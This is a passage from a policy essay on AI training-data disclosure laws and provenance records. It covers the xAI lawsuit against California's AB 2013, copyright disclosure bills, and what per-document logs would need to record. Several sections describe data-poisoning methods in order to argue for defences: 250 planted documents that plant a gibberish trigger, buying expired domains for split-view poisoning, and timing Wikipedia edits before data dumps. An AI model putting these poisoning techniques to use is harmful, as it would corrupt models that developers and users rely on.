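The outcome may depend on how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's claim would be much weaker if the state accepted disclosures as general as OpenAI's, because xAI could then comply without revealing anything valuable. xAI's best point is that the law also covers models released before it passed in 2024, when developers had less reason to expect that they would have to disclose their data.

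*Compelled speech.* The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The main dispute is over which of three tests the court should apply:

| Test | What has to be true of the law | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest tightly | xAI wants this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Judge Bernal applied this test |
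| Relaxed review | It requires factual, uncontroversial information and isn't unduly burdensome | California wants this test |

xAI objects that the state is singling out its data to influence the views its models express. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help people choose between products. For example, a customer may want to know whether a model trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling this "classic commercial speech".

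The company also doubts that consumers benefit. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes its argument that the state's only asserted interest, satisfying "consumer curiosity", is not enough to justify compelled speech. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers decide.

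If California accepts more general summaries, it can more easily show that they reveal no trade secrets, but it will struggle more to show that they help anyone choose a model. OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that a summary can avoid revealing trade secrets, but poor evidence that it helps people choose.

xAI argues that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint, and that a law can be clear enough without an exhaustive list. The open-ended list came up again on appeal, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

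Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the safety disclosures required by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organization's brief opposing xAI, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. A ruling based only on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten the other laws less.

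### Proposals to name individual works

California's AB 412 would go further and make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners who did not receive the required list or notice sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages. Supporters say the bill would give creative workers some leverage against large technology companies.

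The main objection is that developers can't practically find out which works are protected. In an article republished by Techdirt in June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Software companies can register code without making it public, so a developer couldn't compare its data with the registered version. Someone who posts a poem on a forum rarely states who owns it. Mullin also warns that many small developers couldn't afford the lawyers needed to comply, though large companies could.

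These objections are strong against making a developer check every document in its corpus, but weaker against making it say whether a particular work is there. An owner who asks can supply the registration number and a copy, so the developer only has to search its own data. The search might still miss excerpts and altered copies, and a developer that kept no searchable record could not run it at all. OpenAI also opposes this kind of duty. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that a company representative told California lawmakers not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He pointed to OpenAI's growing cooperation with copyright holders.

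AB 412 was before a state Senate committee in June 2026, with new exemptions for universities and government bodies. California's two-year legislative session ended on August 31, and any bill that had not passed by then has to start again.

A copyright owner usually needs some reason to think a developer used her work before she can sue, and only the developer has the records. This weakens Mullin's argument that owners don't need a transparency law because they can already sue. The TRAIN Act, a federal bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let an owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work obtain a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of the works or records that identify them. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill has apparently not passed,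 and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier bill, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, has already lapsed. It would have required developers, before releasing a model, to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they used.

Britain has no such duty either. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, in enough detail for creators to license them and enforce their rights. The government responded on August 27, 2026, agreeing that more transparency could help copyright owners. But it had found no agreement on what developers should disclose in its March report on copyright and AI, so it is still reviewing the options, including a legal duty. It says any requirement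 would have to be useful to creators and workable for developers.

### The rules compared

None of these rules or proposals systematically covers individual documents such as web pages and chat transcripts. The two bills would cover a document only if it were copyrighted.

| Rule | Unit disclosed | Stages of training | Who may see it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) (in force) | Large public datasets and the top scraped domains, with descriptions of other sources | All, but not reported separately | Everyone | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
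| California AB 2013 (in force, under challenge) | Datasets, described at a high level | All, including fine-tuning and testing | Everyone | None of its own, but probably a suit under the Unfair Competition Law |
| California AB 412, as introduced (not known to have passed) | Copyrighted works | Training in general | Copyright owners | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
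| Federal TRAIN Act (proposed) | Copyrighted works | Training in general | A copyright owner with a subpoena | Presumption that the developer copied the work |
| United Kingdom (under review) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None |

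## What would a provenance rule need to catch the documents that matter?

A disclosure rule based on size will usually miss a small group of influential documents. To catch them, the developer has to record every document during training, before anyone knows which ones will matter. Most of this record can stay confidential. Regulators could start by scrutinizing the documents that developers write, generate or commission, since they can't yet select documents by measured influence.

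### Following 250 documents through a size rule

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in their largest corpus. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports 15.9 million domains in C4, a widely used collection of web text. If a developer scraped 260 billion tokens from that many domains, the average domain would supply about 16,000 tokens, and the list of the top 10% of domains that the EU requires would contain about 1.6 million names.

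What the public summary would reveal depends on where the planted documents were:

| Location of the 250 documents | What the summary would show |
|---|---|
| All on one website | The site's name, among 1.6 million others |
| One each on 250 tiny websites | Probably nothing |
| On a large blogging platform | The platform's name, which would be there anyway |
| In a downloaded dataset such as Common Crawl | At most the dataset's name |
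| Among examples written by a contractor | A general description of the contractor's work |

A single site with all 250 documents would certainly be listed, because a corpus of 260 billion tokens has room for at most 619,000 domains of that size. But a small company needs to list at most 1,000 domains, so it would probably omit the site. If the documents were spread across 250 sites, each site would supply only a tenth of the average, so all of them would probably fall below the 10% cutoff.

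A longer list wouldn't help much. If the developer named all 15.9 million domains, the list would include the 250 sites, but nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

Suppose users discover that a certain phrase makes the model produce gibberish. A developer that kept its training text and a record of each document could search for the phrase, find the 250 documents and look up where and when it obtained them. It could then check what else came from those sources and which of its other models were trained on the documents.

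### What to record about each document

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes data provenance, which covers where data came from, from data lineage, which covers how it changed afterward. An investigator needs both:

| Field | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Source address and time of download | Trace a suspicious document and find others from the same place and time |
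| Hash of the text, as downloaded and as used | Check whether a particular text was in the training data and whether anyone altered it |
| Rights status on the download date | Check whether the developer had a license or ignored an opt-out |
| Filters applied | Learn why the document stayed in and what kinds of text the developer removed |
| Number of repetitions | Distinguish a page the model trained on once from one it trained on 32 times |
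| Stage and position in training | Compare copies of the model saved before and after the document, or repeat that part of training |
| Name and version of any model that wrote the text | Check whether the trained model picked up that model's habits |

Official security guidance already recommends some of these fields. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to document how they obtained public training data, including at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time. According to the code, developers will probably discover planted data only after training, if at all, and will then need these records to check whether a reported attack reached their data.

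Recording only a document's web address isn't enough, because the page can change. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, describes an attack called split-view poisoning. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on them have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the content before a developer downloads it. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one image dataset it cost as little as $60.

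A developer can use cryptographic hashes to avoid training on pages that were replaced after a dataset's curator recorded them. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the curator publishes a hash for each page, the developer can discard any page that no longer matches. When the developer scrapes pages itself, it has no earlier version to compare them with, so a hash can only identify what it downloaded.

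The download time matters for a different attack. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copy and get the change into the dataset before editors remove it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. With the exact download time, an investigator can compare the copy with the page's edit history.

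Hashes don't help find similar documents. Each of Souly's planted documents contained different random text, so the hash of one wouldn't match the hashes of the others. The developer therefore has to keep the text itself, or at least a searchable index of it.

A provenance record needs to date a page's rights status because permissions change quickly. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Longpre and colleagues report that in mid-2023, these files completely barred at least one major AI organization's crawler from domains with about 1% of the tokens in three large web corpora. By April 2024, the figure was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% for the largest domains. The sites' terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of the tokens, so they often disagreed with robots.txt. A record that only labels a page "permitted" would leave out whether robots.txt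 or the terms of service gave permission, and when.

### Records in practice

Computer code has some of the best provenance records. Every file in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has identifiers for its exact content and version, as well as records of its source repository, the dates of changes and any licenses that software detected. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) uses these records to attribute code. But code is a favorable case because programmers already keep detailed histories of their files.

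Most other datasets have much poorer records, according to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets by volunteer researchers. More than 70% had no license specified on popular hosting sites. The researchers reduced this to 30% by tracing the datasets back to their creators. Of the licenses they analyzed on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, 66% were in a different category from the license the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

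A later audit by the initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,717 text datasets for post-training. It found that 79% of the tokens were in datasets whose licenses allowed commercial use or didn't mention it, even though at least one source restricted it. That source was often a commercial model whose owner prohibits using its output to build competing products. The records of synthetic text were also incomplete. The most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which accounted for 15% of the synthetic datasets.

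Much of this information disappears when people combine datasets and republish them without the original documentation. A rule that required every developer to fill in a rights field would therefore produce many wrong entries stated as fact. The rule should let developers write "unknown" and require them to state where any license information came from. Dataset publishers would also have to pass on their records.

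A small developer can keep better records than these. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models, called Metis-1.6, that a single researcher built from scratch. Vollmer divided 804.76 billion tokens of pretraining text into 806 files, or shards, and recorded a hash for each shard and another for the whole collection. The paper also gives exact token counts for three phases of pretraining, the last of which used 5% of the tokens for carefully chosen technical text.

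An investigator can later use these hashes to prove that nobody has altered the data. But an average shard holds about a billion tokens, and all 250 of Souly's documents would make up only 0.04% of it. A shard's hash can't show whether a particular document is inside, so the investigator would still need the text and a record for each document.

Vollmer's report also shows why the program that feeds documents to the model should write the log. The settings named one optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, but the training software never read that setting and used a different optimizer throughout pretraining. The loss did not reveal the mistake. A developer could just as easily plan to use a document once and accidentally use it ten times.

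### What should trigger closer scrutiny?

No regulator could examine billions of documents individually, so a rule also has to specify which ones deserve a closer look. There are three possible triggers:

| Trigger | Main weakness | Enforceable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, such as the largest domains | Misses small sets with large effects | Yes |
| Measured influence | Depends on the method, the training run and the behaviors tested | No |
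| Type, such as post-training data | Misses documents that outsiders plant on the web | Yes, if the definition is narrow |

Volume is the easiest criterion to check, because two people who count the same tokens get the same answer. Using it is a reasonable way to find large copyright owners whose work a developer used.

Measured influence comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it isn't reliable enough to base a legal duty on. According to *DebugLM* (2026), influence scores become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals, as nearly all commercial models do. The scores are more useful after a specific problem has appeared, when an auditor could use them to choose which documents to read and then retrain a model without the suspect ones.

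The third option is to examine the types of documents that experiments have linked to large changes in behavior. These include post-training data, synthetic documents that teach a disposition, and texts that describe the model, such as Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution. Developers know which of these they made or ordered, so they can't plausibly claim they can't find them. Open Future (2024) proposed that developers disclose the purpose of each dataset, such as instruction tuning, but the Commission's template doesn't require this.

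A provenance rule needs a narrow definition of the documents it covers. About two thirds of the largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining tokens were synthetic, so a rule covering all synthetic text would single out most of that corpus. Covering all text about AI would also be too broad, since Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of their pretraining text to get rid of most of it. A better definition would cover documents that a developer wrote, generated, commissioned or deliberately repeated to shape how the model behaves. The rule should apply at every stage of training, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by moving its post-training examples into midtraining.

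This trigger would still miss Souly's documents if a stranger had planted them on the web, as would any trigger based on what a developer knows in advance. This is the main reason to record every document, even if regulators initially examine only a few types.

### Objections and replies

A full record would expose trade secrets by showing competitors which sources a developer values and how it filters them. The European Commission kept this information out of its public template for that reason. This is a strong reason not to publish the record but a weak reason not to keep one, because auditors could search it on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. Cryptography may eventually reduce how much auditors need to see. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way for a developer to prove that it fine-tuned a model on the data it declared, without revealing the data.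 But such a proof can't establish that the developer described the data's origin correctly.

Chat transcripts and web pages often contain personal information, and hashing doesn't always hide it. Someone who suspects that a short text contains a certain name and phone number can hash their guess and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this. Deletion is a harder problem. The NSA recommends a signed ledger to which developers can only add entries, but accepts that they may need to delete old material. If a user asks a developer to delete a transcript, the developer could remove the text and keep an entry with its type, stage and deletion date. Investigators would then be unable to search that text, which seems an acceptable loss.

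Small developers would need little space to store provenance records. If each entry takes 500 bytes and documents average 1,680 tokens, the records for a corpus of 260 billion tokens would take about 77 gigabytes. Records for the largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining data would take about 4.5 terabytes, compared with roughly 8 petabytes for an index of compressed gradients. Keeping the text takes more space, but developers already have to store it for training. Researching the rights to old datasets is more expensive, and took the Data Provenance Initiative months of work by specialists. Small developers could reasonably be exempt from that research as long as they preserve whatever records they receive.

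Naming influential sources could help attackers. Anthropic argues that publishing the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main problem is getting any document into the training data, and knowing how many are needed doesn't solve that. A list of small websites that a developer always includes, with the dates of its next downloads, would help solve that problem. Developers should therefore keep download schedules and the weights of individual sources confidential. Publishing a list of past sources is less risky if the developer checks hashes before using the same pages again.

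### Who should see the record?

Public summaries let journalists, researchers and creators look for problems without asking permission. They can also expose a regulator that isn't doing its job. But a summary short enough to read can't cover individual documents, so it works best for general facts, such as the main datasets, the largest domains, and the kinds of documents the developer wrote to shape the model's behavior.

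A creator usually wants to know only whether the developer trained on their work. The developer could answer this through a search service without publishing the whole corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* argues that developers who don't release their training data should at least provide an index that others can query. The European Commission recommends voluntary answers, but these would cover only particular domains. A useful service would search for passages as well as domains, since copies of a work often appear on other sites. It would also need to limit the number of searches, so that nobody could use it to reconstruct the corpus or look up private information.

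Regulators and independent auditors need access to the complete record, the text, and saved copies of the model. Only they could trace an unwanted behavior to a group of documents and test the explanation by retraining. But if their access is confidential, the public has to trust them to investigate. Blankvoort and colleagues note that developers are expected to meet most of the AI Act's requirements through confidential documentation.

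Auditors also need to know whether the developer rewrote the record after a complaint. The developer could publish a single hash of the complete record when it releases a model, much as Vollmer did for the Metis data. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. Publishing a hash wouldn't expose a document that the developer left out from the start. To look for omissions, an auditor could rerun a random stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, using only the recorded documents, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.
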